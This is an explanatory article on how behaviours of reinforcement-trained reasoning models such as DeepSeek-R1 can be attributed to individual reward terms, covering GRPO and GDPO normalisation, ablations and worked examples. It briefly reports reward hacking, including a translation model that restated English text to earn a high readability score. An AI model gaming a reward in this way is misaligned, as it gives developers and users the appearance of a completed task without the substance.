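# Attributing the behaviour of reinforcement-trained reasoning models to individual reward terms

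## What is a reward term, and what does it mean to attribute a behaviour to one?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, sometimes thousands of words, before it gives an answer. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, or reward, is often the sum of several separately scored parts, called reward terms. One term may reward a correct final answer, another a required layout, and another keeping to a single language.

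Reinforcement-trained reasoning models tend to write at length, separate their reasoning from their answer, sometimes change language halfway through a thought, and write "wait" before going back over a step. Attributing one of these habits to the reward term that seems to explain it is a causal claim, and the reward is only one of several possible causes.

### How developers make a reasoning model

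The developer first pretrains a network to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, according to the company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). That text was mostly Chinese and English and included a lot of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages contained answers that OpenAI's models had written, so the network may have learned to respond like other AI systems before it received any reward.

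Many developers now add mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data, often including worked reasoning. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) describe it as a bridge between broad pretraining text and the narrower tasks of RL. They also explain that the early stages make attribution hard because the composition of most pretraining corpora is unknown, so outsiders cannot establish which reasoning skills a model had before RL. To avoid this problem, they trained small 100-million-parameter models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems whose structure they controlled.

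The base model is the model before fine-tuning and RL. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate given example responses. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025), a survey of attempts to replicate that model, gives the SFT loss as the average of −log π(c | q), where q is a question, c is a worked solution and π(c | q) is the probability the model gives to that solution. Minimising this loss weights every token of the solution equally, so the model learns the solution's mannerisms along with its mathematics. The survey notes that DeepSeek did not release its training data for SFT or RL.

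RL gives the model only a score, with no example to copy. Some developers apply it to a base model without first fine-tuning on examples, which is called zero-RL. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. DeepSeek-R1 instead went through SFT on a few thousand "cold-start" examples, a first stage of RL, a second round of SFT on about 800,000 samples, and a second stage of RL lasting 1,700 steps. A behaviour of the finished R1 could have come from any of those four stages or from pretraining.

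### What a reward does to the odds of a response

A rollout is one complete response sampled from the model during training. In each of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, 512 in all. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), computes each rollout's advantage by comparing its reward with the rewards of the other rollouts for the same question. A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens more probable in their context, and a negative one makes them less probable.

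GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*), so the update does not separate the tokens that led to the reward from the rest. If a correct solution happens to contain "wait", the update makes that word slightly more likely, along with the algebra around it. The same parameters produce all of the model's responses, so the change also carries over to similar responses on other questions.

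Training also depends on what the model already produces. Suppose the reward depends only on correctness, and none of the 16 rollouts for a question is correct. All 16 score zero, so no rollout scores above another and the model learns nothing from the question. Liu and colleagues conclude more generally that RL cannot improve a base model that never samples a correct answer. Likewise, training can directly reinforce a habit only if it appears in the rollouts. The base-model prior is the probability that the base model gives to a behaviour before training. A habit with a prior of one in ten would appear in about 50 of the 512 rollouts at the first step. With a prior of one in a million, it would appear about five times in the whole run of 5.3 million rollouts, unless training raised its rate indirectly.

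### The reward terms of DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero's reward had two terms, and *DeepSeek-R1* defines them as follows.

The accuracy reward evaluates whether the response is correct. For a mathematics problem, the model must give its final answer in a specified form, such as inside a box, and a rule compares it with the reference answer: a match pays 1 and anything else pays 0. For competition programming, a compiler runs the model's code against a set of test cases. The format reward pays the model for enclosing its reasoning between an opening and a closing "think" tag. The total is

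Reward(rule) = Reward(accuracy) + Reward(format),

with equal weight on the two. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks, because it had seen such models invite reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score highly without doing what the developer wanted.

The paper is not quite consistent about this. Its introduction describes the reward as based only on the correctness of the final answer, and the format reward appears only in the section on reward design. A reader who stopped at the introduction would attribute every change in R1-Zero to the accuracy reward.

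For R1, DeepSeek added a language consistency reward, because R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning. The term is a proportion:

Reward(language) = number of words in the target language ÷ number of words,

counted over the reasoning. DeepSeek added it directly to the final reward. The second RL stage had more terms again, since it also covered general requests such as writing tasks, and for those DeepSeek paid out the score of a learned reward model plus a format reward.

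Labels such as "format reward" mean different things in different papers. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) uses an R1-style sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, each 0 or 1. Its format reward also requires at least 100 characters of reasoning, so it partly rewards length. *R3S* (2026), on multilingual reasoning, uses checks on language, repetition and format as a gate instead of adding up separate rewards. A response that passes every check scores 1 if its answer is correct and 0.1 if it is wrong. A response that fails any check scores 0, so a correct answer in the wrong language gets no reward. With this kind of gate, the language check changes the reward for accuracy, and neither has a separate share of the total.

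### Attribution as a counterfactual

To attribute a behaviour to a reward term is to make a claim about a training run that differs in one respect: if the developer had left this term out and kept all else the same, the behaviour would occur at a different rate. For a behaviour b and a term k,

effect of k on b = (average rate of b after training with all terms) − (average rate of b after training with all terms except k).

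"All else" covers the base model, the questions, the prompt template, the algorithm, the number of steps and the limit on response length. The averages are over training seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run, because two runs with identical settings will not produce identical models.

RL researchers also use "attribution" in other senses. *D'BEAST* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving agents, distinguishes two kinds of work. One traces an agent's decisions to its training data, for instance by retraining without one cluster of past experiences. The other changes the reward and compares the resulting agents. The definition above belongs with the second kind.

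An effect defined this way holds for a particular setup. *TRACE* (2026), which trains agents to find the causes behind a change in data, gives a clear example, though for a test score rather than a habit of style. Starting from a fine-tuned model, RL with a graded reward brought the rate of complete identifications to 0.596, and adding a term that specifically rewarded completeness brought it to 0.757. Starting from a base model without fine-tuning, the same fuller reward brought the rate to only 0.434. The extra term therefore added 0.16 for the fine-tuned model, and fine-tuning first added 0.32 under the fuller reward. The ablation did not test the base model without the extra term, so the term's effect on that model is unknown.

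Published accounts often rely on weaker evidence than a counterfactual. One common claim is that the behaviour became more frequent during training. DeepSeek counted ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", in R1-Zero's output and found that they became five to seven times as frequent. It took this to suggest that RL plays a key role. That may well be right about RL as a whole, but the count doesn't show how much of the increase came from the accuracy reward and how much from the format reward, because both were present throughout training.

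A behaviour may also correlate with high reward. This correlation matters among rollouts for a single question, because GRPO acts on the differences in reward between them. But a correlation with the total reward does not show which term produced it. A correlation across questions is also confounded by difficulty, since hard problems tend to produce both longer answers and more mistakes, whatever effect length has on accuracy for any one problem. A behaviour can also become more common with training without being associated with success. Liu and colleagues ran the finished R1-Zero on questions from the MATH dataset and found more self-reflection than in its base model, but responses that contained self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

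### What a term asks for, and what comes along with it

When a scoring rule measures a trait directly, the rule is an obvious candidate cause of that trait, and we can predict the direction of its effect. For example, the format reward checks for tags, and the language consistency reward counts words in the target language. Other traits are not in any scoring rule. R1-Zero's accuracy reward does not measure length, checking one's work or use of the word "wait". If it increased any of these, it did so as a side effect, either because the habit helped the model reach correct answers or because it happened to occur in correct rollouts.

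The same trait can be directly rewarded in one model and a side effect in another. Long answers in R1-Zero were a side effect at most, since no term rewarded them. Other developers include length in the reward. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey, lists length-based rewards that limit the reasoning chain as a standard type. DeepSeek later trained a model under such a constraint and reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that performance improved further once the restriction was removed. Classifying a trait correctly therefore requires reading the particular model's scoring rule.

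Even when a reward term targets a trait, it may not have caused that trait. R1-Zero's prompt template told the model to put its reasoning and its answer in tags. The format reward was also given for using the reasoning tags, so the prompt, the reward, or both could have caused the model to use them. The accuracy reward affects layout too, because a rule that checks for the answer in a box gives no credit for a correct answer outside it.

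### The rival sources

Of the rival explanations, the base-model prior has the most evidence. Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 MATH questions under R1-Zero's own prompt template and found that it already wrote "wait", "Aha" and "verify the problem" before any RL. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tracked "wait" through the released checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3. Its frequency rose from about 0.04 per thousand tokens after pretraining to 4.03 after mid-training, both before RL. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied zero-RL to a range of base models and reports that they developed in distinct ways. An observer who knows only one lineage can therefore easily mistake a trait of the base model for an effect of the reward. *Olmo 3* (2025) released its pretraining and mid-training data partly for this reason, and removed overlaps with that data from its RL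 questions so that leaked material would not be mistaken for a result of RL.

The training algorithm can affect behaviour independently of the reward. The original GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length, which Liu and colleagues argue favours long wrong answers whatever is being rewarded. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that PPO, an alternative algorithm, may instead discourage long responses, because its usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model adds up token by token. The same reward could therefore yield longer answers under one algorithm than under the other. Kou and colleagues saw a similar difference in how often models used the word "wait". The RL recipes released with two open models multiplied the use of the word where the base model already used it, while a GRPO recipe without the drift penalty, started from the same base, did not.

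Data and settings, including the prompt template, form a third group. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model popular in replications, solved 69.0% of the MATH500 test problems when Liu and colleagues gave it the bare question, 50.6% under the Qwen template and 0.0% under the R1 template. A run that starts under the R1 template can therefore show a large rise in accuracy, part of which only recovers accuracy that the template had suppressed. Training examples also affect behaviour. R1 tends to use "I" in its reasoning where R1-Zero used "we" or avoided first-person pronouns. No reward term mentions pronouns, and *DeepSeek-R1* traces the difference to the cold-start examples, which annotators had rewritten in a conversational first person. The paper also suggests that the Chinese and English pretraining data may explain R1-Zero's language mixing. It attributes a jump in both response length and performance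 to a change in the maximum rollout length, which DeepSeek doubled from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200.

Chance also affects which behaviours a model learns. The random seed affects which rollouts the model samples, and small accidents can grow. A phrase that happens to appear in several correct rollouts early in training becomes more probable, so it appears more often and has more chances to earn reward. Published error bars often leave out this source of variation. Kou and colleagues state that each of the open training histories they followed comes from a single run, so their intervals cover the variation from sampling answers from a finished model, but not the variation between training runs.

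Researchers separate these sources by choosing what to hold fixed. An ablation repeats the training run with one component removed. For example, *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model with all its reward components and then dropped them one at a time. A random-reward run keeps the training procedure but assigns rewards at random, so they carry no information about correctness.

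| Comparison | What differs | What it isolates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model against base model, both sampled under the same prompt | The whole of training after the base model | The share that the base-model prior and the template already supplied | Which part of training produced the rest |
| Full reward against an ablation of one term | That term | The effect of the term in this setup | Chance, unless both runs have repeats |
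| Random-reward run against its own base model | Training without information about correctness | What the algorithm and data do by themselves | What a true accuracy reward would add |
| Repeated seeds of one recipe | Only the random choices | The spread due to chance | Everything the runs share |
| Same reward with another base model, algorithm or template | That one ingredient | How far the outcome depends on the ingredient | The effect of any single reward term |

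### A worked example

A before-and-after comparison can be very misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a laboratory trains a base model with an accuracy reward and a format reward, and measures how often the model checks its own answers. The base model, given only the questions, does so in 10% of responses, and the trained model does so in 60%. The laboratory attributes the 50-point gain to the accuracy reward.

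A second team samples the base model again, this time with the training template, and repeats training with three seeds for each version of the reward.

| Condition | Share of responses that check the answer | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, bare question | 10% | 10% |
| Base model, training template | 30% | 30% |
| Trained on format reward only | 50%, 44%, 50% | 48% |
| Trained on accuracy and format rewards | 60%, 53%, 55% | 56% |

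The template alone accounts for 20 of the 50 points. Training without the accuracy reward adds another 18, but this design cannot show how much of that comes from the format reward, the algorithm or the data. The accuracy reward adds 8. The last 4 points are luck, because the laboratory happened to publish the highest of the three full runs. The announced effect of 50 points was therefore about six times the estimated effect of the accuracy reward. With three runs on each side, a standard 95% interval for that estimate runs from about 0 to 16 points, so the real effect might be close to zero.

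The opposite error is to miss an effect that a reward term did have. In DeepSeek's ablation of the language consistency reward on a smaller model, consistency held steady with the term and gradually deteriorated without it. Someone who compared only the start and end of the run with the term would see no change and conclude that the reward had done nothing.

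## How does one term act when several are added together?

An ablation requires a second training run, but part of the question can be answered beforehand with algebra, because the training algorithm determines how each reward term enters each update. In the simplest form of RL, each term contributes to the update separately, and the contributions add up. GRPO rescales the summed reward, so each term's contribution also depends on how the other terms vary.

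### One gradient per term

Take a single prompt, and let π(o) be the probability that the model answers it with response o. The total reward is a weighted sum,

R(o) = w₁R₁(o) + w₂R₂(o) + …,

in which R₁ might be the accuracy reward and R₂ the format reward, and the developer chooses the weights w₁ and w₂. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the expected reward J, which is the sum of π(o)R(o) over all possible responses. The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest. Only the probabilities depend on the parameters, so ∇J is the sum of R(o)∇π(o). The identity ∇π(o) = π(o)∇log π(o) turns that sum into an average over the model's own rollouts:

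∇J = E[R(o) ∇log π(o)].

E stands for the average, and ∇log π(o) is the direction that makes response o more probable. Substituting the weighted sum gives

∇J = w₁E[R₁(o) ∇log π(o)] + w₂E[R₂(o) ∇log π(o)] + …

Each reward term has its own gradient, and the term's weight scales only that gradient. If the developer drops the format reward, the accuracy reward's contribution to the current training step does not change.

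Subtracting a constant from the reward leaves the gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to one and the average of ∇log π(o) is therefore zero. Algorithms use this to subtract the average reward from each rollout's reward, which reduces noise. The gradient is still a sum of one part per reward term, with each term's own average subtracted from it.

This separation holds only within one step. The step changes the model, which then generates different rollouts, so in later steps the accuracy reward scores responses that the format reward has already influenced.

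### GRPO's shared denominator

In GRPO, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) ÷ (standard deviation of R),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group of rollouts for the same prompt. In practice a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, write this out for a reward with several terms. For two terms, with the weights folded into them, the numerator is

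(R₁ᵢ − mean of R₁) + (R₂ᵢ − mean of R₂)

and the denominator is the square root of

Var(R₁) + Var(R₂) + 2Cov(R₁, R₂).

The variance, Var, is the square of the standard deviation. The covariance, Cov, is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means, and it is positive when the two tend to be high in the same rollouts.

A term that gives every rollout in the group the same score adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator, since each score equals the mean. In R1-Zero, the format reward could therefore act only on questions where some but not all of the 16 rollouts used the tags. When every rollout earns the format reward, it has no effect on the current step, but it remains a safeguard because if a rollout later drops the tags, the scores differ again and the term favors the rollouts that kept them.

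When both terms vary, they share a denominator. For example, two groups might each have two rollouts, with accuracy and format rewards of 0 or 1. In group A the rollouts differ only in accuracy, and in group B one rollout scores higher on both.

| Group | Accuracy | Format | Total | GRPO advantages | Advantages with each term normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
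| B | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |

The total rewards in group A have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while those in group B have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so it gives the two groups the same advantages, even though the better rollout in B satisfied twice as many requirements as the better rollout in A. Dividing each reward term by its own standard deviation before adding the terms preserves this difference.

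Group B also shows why a term's share of the advantage can differ from the effect of removing it. GRPO gives the better rollout an advantage of +1, of which accuracy and format each supply 0.5. Without the format reward, the totals would be 0 and 1, but the advantages would still be −1 and +1 because accuracy's contribution would double. Either of two perfectly correlated terms can replace the other in this way. Developers sometimes build such correlation into a reward. The coding reward that Hu and colleagues used has separate terms for valid syntax, compiling, running and passing tests, and a program can reach each stage only by completing the one before it.

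Negatively correlated terms instead shrink the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Suppose two terms each have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of −0.9. Their sum has a standard deviation of only 0.22, so GRPO multiplies each term's deviations by about 4.5, compared with 2 if the term were alone. The two terms' deviations mostly cancel, and GRPO amplifies what is left. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) identifies this as a source of instability, since the remainder may be largely noise.

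GRPO also discards the breakdown of the reward. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that if the competing rollouts are fixed, a rollout's advantage depends only on the total of its scores. Under R1-Zero's reward, a correct answer without tags and a wrong answer with tags both total 1, so they would receive the same advantage in the same group. The group as a whole can still favour correctness or tags, depending on which more often accompanies high totals.

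### Which behaviours a term selects

We need a rule for how advantages change the rate of a behaviour. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard result for the best single update when the objective penalises moving away from the current model. The new probability of a response is its current probability multiplied by exp(ηR), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one, where R is the sum of the reward terms and η sets the size of the step. Since the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, each reward term multiplies the probability by its own factor.

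For a small step this becomes

new π(o) ≈ π(o)[1 + η(R(o) − mean of R)].

Let b equal 1 for a response that shows some behaviour and 0 for one that does not. Adding up the changes over all the responses that show it gives

change in the rate of b ≈ η Cov(b, R) = η[w₁Cov(b, R₁) + w₂Cov(b, R₂) + …].

A behaviour spreads in proportion to its covariance with the reward, and each term's push is its weight times its own covariance with the behaviour. Population geneticists use the same relation, the Price equation, with fitness in place of reward. If p is the current rate of the behaviour, the covariance with any term can also be written as

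Cov(b, Rₖ) = p(1 − p) × (mean of Rₖ with the behaviour − mean of Rₖ without it).

When a habit is very rare, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so the habit spreads slowly at first even if it is helpful. The formula applies equally to habits that accompany a high reward without causing it.

The rule is an idealisation that covers one prompt and one small step. It assumes natural-gradient updates, which measure a step by how far the model's output probabilities move instead of how far its parameters move. It also lets the probability of each response change freely, while a real network changes many at once. Actual training estimates the covariances from a few rollouts, and GRPO adds complications, such as dividing by response length and clipping large changes in a token's probability. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is less of a problem, because it divides all the terms on a given prompt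 by the same positive number, which changes the size of the total push but not its sign.

Two terms can oppose each other. In an invented example, a model writes eight rollouts for a mathematics question, and four of them mix languages.

| Rollouts | Number | Correct | Language consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix languages | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Keep to one language | 4 | 2 | 1.0 |

The rate of mixing is 0.5, so p(1 − p) is 0.25. The mean accuracy reward is 0.75 with mixing and 0.50 without, which gives a covariance of 0.25 × 0.25 = +0.0625. For the language consistency reward the difference is 0.6 − 1.0, which gives 0.25 × (−0.4) = −0.1. With a weight of 1 on accuracy and w on language consistency, the total is

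0.0625 − 0.1w.

Mixing becomes more common if w is below 0.625 and less common if w is above it. With equal weights the total is −0.0375, so mixing declines, even though the accuracy reward alone would have increased it.

If one fewer of the mixed-language rollouts had been correct, both halves would have had two correct answers and the accuracy covariance would have been zero. A real run averages over thousands of prompts, which removes much of the effect of any single rollout.

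### A term's weight is not its influence

Giving R1-Zero's two terms equal weights did not make them equally influential. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when reward terms are uncorrelated with each other, each term's correlation with GRPO's advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. In one of the paper's simulations, two rewards had standard deviations of 1 and 5, for which the formula gives correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98. Ordinary 0-or-1 rewards can differ just as much. An accuracy reward that half of the rollouts earn has a standard deviation of 0.5, while a format reward that 99% of them earn has one of about 0.1, again a ratio of five to one.

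In a translation experiment from the same paper, Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, the readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while the accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model restated the text in English instead of translating it, and received a readability score of 0.99. An automated judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's in only 35.6% of cases. When the researchers divided each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, that figure was 68.8%.

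Rewards on unrelated scales make the imbalance worse. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models without reference answers, using one reward for agreement among rollouts and another for the model's confidence in its own tokens. Agreement runs from 0 to 1, but the scale of the confidence score depends on vocabulary size. When they added the two rewards before normalising, confidence dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten.

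High variance does not by itself favour any behaviour. A term whose scores vary at random has, on average, no covariance with anything the model does, but it still enlarges the denominator and so weakens every other term. Ichihara and colleagues tested a similar case, in which a small network chose among 50 options and received three rewards. The noisiest reward had a standard deviation of 10 around each option's true value, while the true values differed by about 1. Across five seeds, GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all.

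### Normalising each term separately

The best-known remedy is NVIDIA's GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization). The algorithm normalises each term within the group, adds the weighted results, and then normalises the sums across the whole training batch (Liu, Dong and colleagues, *GDPO*, 2026). Ichihara and colleagues had already proposed normalising each term within the group. *GDPO* works through the example of groups A and B and gets ±0.71 and ±1.41 instead of ±1 and ±2, because it uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rollouts.

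The choice between GRPO and GDPO can determine whether a behaviour becomes more or less common. In the language-mixing example, the standard deviation is 0.484 for the accuracy reward and 0.2 for the language consistency reward. Dividing each covariance by its own term's standard deviation gives +0.129 and −0.5, so the break-even weight on language consistency falls from 0.625 under GRPO to about 0.26 under GDPO. With a weight of 0.4, GRPO would make mixing more common and GDPO would make it less common, from the same rollouts and the same reward. If mixing lowered the language score by only a tenth, to 0.9, the break-even weight would be 2.5 under GRPO but still about 0.26 under GDPO.

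Liu, Dong and colleagues tested GDPO first on tool calling, where a model has to choose an external function and fill in its arguments. The format reward was 0 or 1 and the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3. They trained two Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps, with four rollouts per question, and averaged the results over five runs. These are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
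|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

On the 3-billion-parameter model GDPO's lead was smaller, at 40.87% against 39.20% for accuracy and 82.23% against 81.64% for format. The version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation is the one in which the terms simply add. Dr. GRPO, a variant from Liu, Chen and colleagues, and DeepSeek-V3.2 also drop this division. In this comparison, the model trained without the division learned nothing from the format reward. A likely reason is the difference in scale. In a group where only the format differed, ordinary GRPO would scale that difference up. Without the division, the difference stays at 1, while correctness can differ by as much as 6 elsewhere in the batch.

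The second test used mathematics problems, with a correctness reward and a length reward of 1 for any response of at most 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, tied in one and less accurate in four, so the accuracy results don't support the paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO. GDPO's largest accuracy lead was on AIME, a mathematics competition, where the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model scored 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. Before training with either method, the model scored 29.8%, and 91.5% of its responses exceeded the length limit.

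Liu, Dong and colleagues then varied the weight on the length reward for the 7-billion-parameter model. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points under GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 under GDPO. Overlong responses clearly increased only at 0.25. They attribute this to the model satisfying an easy objective first, almost regardless of its weight. A compatible reading, based on the covariance rule, is that when correctness favours long responses and the length reward favours short ones, reducing the weight slows the shortening but does not reverse it until the weight falls below the break-even point. A developer who halves the weight and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the length reward has no effect.

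Giving the length reward only for correct answers made the effect of its weight more predictable, with overlong responses rising steadily as the weight fell. At full weight, this change raised GDPO's AIME score from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. But the length reward then also rewards correctness, so the gain in accuracy could come through the length term.

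Adding a term can also alter behaviour that the new term does not measure. On coding problems, the same paper compared a reward for passed tests and length with one that also included a term for bug-free code. Under GRPO, the extra term reduced the share of buggy programs on the Apps benchmark from 25.0% to 20.3%, but the share of overlong responses rose from 5.2% to 11.2%. Overlong responses became slightly rarer on the Codeforces problems, and some of the increase on Apps may be due to chance.

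### Objections to GDPO

Other groups have found smaller gains. Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of a Qwen coding model with seven reward terms and compared average scores on four benchmarks.

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.96% | 25.95% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.59% | 35.40% |
| 3 billion | 43.29% | 43.41% |
| 7 billion | 47.28% | 48.88% |

Only the largest model shows a noticeable difference. On scientific questions, Liang and colleagues measured a combined score for format and accuracy. GDPO scored 44.96 to GRPO's 41.44 on the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, but the two were almost level on a Qwen model of the same size (63.30 and 63.18), and GDPO was slightly behind on a larger one (68.01 and 68.71). Both groups were promoting rival methods, so they had little reason to maximize GDPO's performance. Even so, their near-ties suggest that GDPO's advantage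 depends on the task and the model.

Liang and colleagues also object to GDPO in principle, because it still merges all the rewards into one number per rollout before the update. They argue that this makes it an implicit way of choosing weights, and that conflicting objectives still compete for the same parameters. They instead train a separate version of the model's behaviour for each reward and combine the versions when the model generates text. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which studies agents that converse with people in need of care, criticises GDPO more narrowly, for collapsing the rewards for individual turns into one score before normalising and for treating safety as just one of five terms.

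Correlated terms are another difficulty. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, normalised five terms separately when training a search agent, and none of his four variants beat a single combined reward. He attributes this to correlation between the terms. An agent that searches well tends to support its answers with evidence but also to spend more, so the effects of the separate terms partly cancel. This is weak evidence against GDPO itself, because Verma states that his method is a different scheme, although it shares GDPO's initials and basic step. In addition, one variant was unstable or crashed and another ran out of memory.

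Normalising each reward separately can also magnify rare events. If 15 of 16 rollouts use the required tags, the standard deviation of the format reward is 0.24, and the one rollout that omits them receives −3.9 from that term. Under GRPO, with half the rollouts correct, the format reward would contribute between about −1.5 and −1.9. The larger penalty may be desirable if the omission matters, but much less so if the checker made a mistake. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, in GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation makes the estimated gradient noisier on prompts where the reward hardly varies. The same reasoning should apply to each term that GDPO normalises.

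When two equally weighted terms add up to the same total for every rollout, GDPO gives every rollout zero advantage, because the normalised scores on the two terms are exact opposites. GRPO also gives zero advantages in this case, since the totals are all equal. Liu, Dong and colleagues state that GDPO would give non-zero advantages for three rollouts that score 1, 1 and 0 on one term and 0, 0 and 1 on another, but every total there is 1, so with equal weights the advantages are zero.

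GDPO does not make the terms fully independent either. Its last step divides by a standard deviation for the whole batch, which depends on every term, so removing one term changes the contributions of the others. In a batch of only groups A and B, accuracy would contribute 0.63 to the better rollout in each group, but 1 if the developer removed the format reward. This coupling is easier to handle than GRPO's because it rescales accuracy equally on every prompt in the batch.

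### Effects on prompts where the term never applied

All of these calculations treat a prompt in isolation, but the model's shared parameters carry each update over to other prompts. Write gₖ(q) for the gradient of term k on prompt q. A small step along it changes the log-probability of a response o′ to a different prompt q′ by approximately

η wₖ gₖ(q) · ∇log π(o′ | q′).

The dot denotes a dot product, which is positive when two directions agree, negative when they oppose each other and zero when they are at right angles. Although term k never scored o′, it makes o′ more or less probable unless the product is zero. In the second RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, for example, writing requests earned no accuracy reward, but the accuracy reward on mathematics questions could still have changed the model's responses to writing requests. A term can likewise affect responses to a prompt on which it gives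 every rollout the same score.

How strongly prompts affect one another seems to vary over training. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) tracked gradients on two collections of mathematics problems and found that those from different problems were nearly at right angles early in training and increasingly aligned later. A single early step on one problem would therefore have little effect on the others, although many small effects in the same direction can add up. Habits of style may carry over more readily than mathematical content, since an opening tag or the word "wait" looks much the same in every response while the algebra differs. A developer who checks only the rewards given on writing requests could therefore miss that the accuracy reward had changed the model's writing. A comparison with a run trained without the accuracy reward would include such indirect effects.

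## What changes when one term is removed?

An ablation measures a reward term's effect over a whole training run, while the algebra of a single update can be used to predict only which way the term pushes at that step. The language consistency reward is a good case to study because different groups have removed it, added it, and varied it together with another term.

### Three ways to design the comparison

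If a reward always includes the accuracy reward and can also include either, both or neither of two further terms, A and B, there are four possible training runs. The rate of some behaviour after training is y(AB) with both terms, y(A) with only A, y(B) with only B, and y(0) with neither.

Leaving one out compares the full reward with the same reward minus A, so the effect of A is y(AB) − y(B). Adding one in starts from the accuracy reward alone, and the effect is y(A) − y(0). The two answers agree only if A does the same thing whether or not B is present. The gap between them is the interaction:

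interaction = y(AB) − y(A) − y(B) + y(0).

Calculating it takes all four runs.

Removing one term at a time can understate or overstate a term's effect. Suppose term A penalises very long responses, term B penalises repeated sentences, and either alone is enough to stop a model from rambling. Removing just one changes nothing because the other still prevents the rambling. A developer who trusted those two ablations would drop both terms and get the rambling back. If two terms work only in combination, removing either one eliminates the whole effect, so the effects measured in the two ablations add up to twice what the terms achieved together.

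The main argument for removing one term at a time is that it takes fewer training runs. With five removable terms, it takes 6 runs, whereas testing every combination takes 32, not counting repeats.

### DeepSeek removes the language consistency reward

DeepSeek's ablation tested the language consistency reward on the smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. The model's language consistency decayed only without the reward. With the reward, its mathematics scores were about the same and its coding scores were slightly lower. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek accepted this slight loss because people find the resulting text more readable.

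This is good evidence that the term restrains language mixing, but it doesn't show where the mixing began, because the model already mixed languages when the experiment started. In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested the same released model, before any further training, on the MMATH benchmark's 374 mathematics problems, each available in ten languages. The model both reasoned and answered in the language of the question for 96% of the English questions, 71% of the Chinese, 17% of the French and 2% of the Korean. The habit could have come from pretraining, from R1's outputs or from the training that produced those outputs, and an ablation that starts from the finished model can't distinguish between these sources.

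### Two terms in all four combinations

Zhang and colleagues then trained a model of their own, M-Thinker, whose reward has four parts. A format check and a language check act as a gate, and a response that fails either one scores −1. A response that passes both scores

accuracy × (1 + alignment),

where accuracy is 0 or 1. For the alignment term, a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, acts as judge. It takes a correct English solution that the model wrote to the same problem, lists the key intermediate results, and scores the share of them that reappear in the new reasoning, from 0 to 1. The term is meant to carry the model's English reasoning ability over to its weaker languages.

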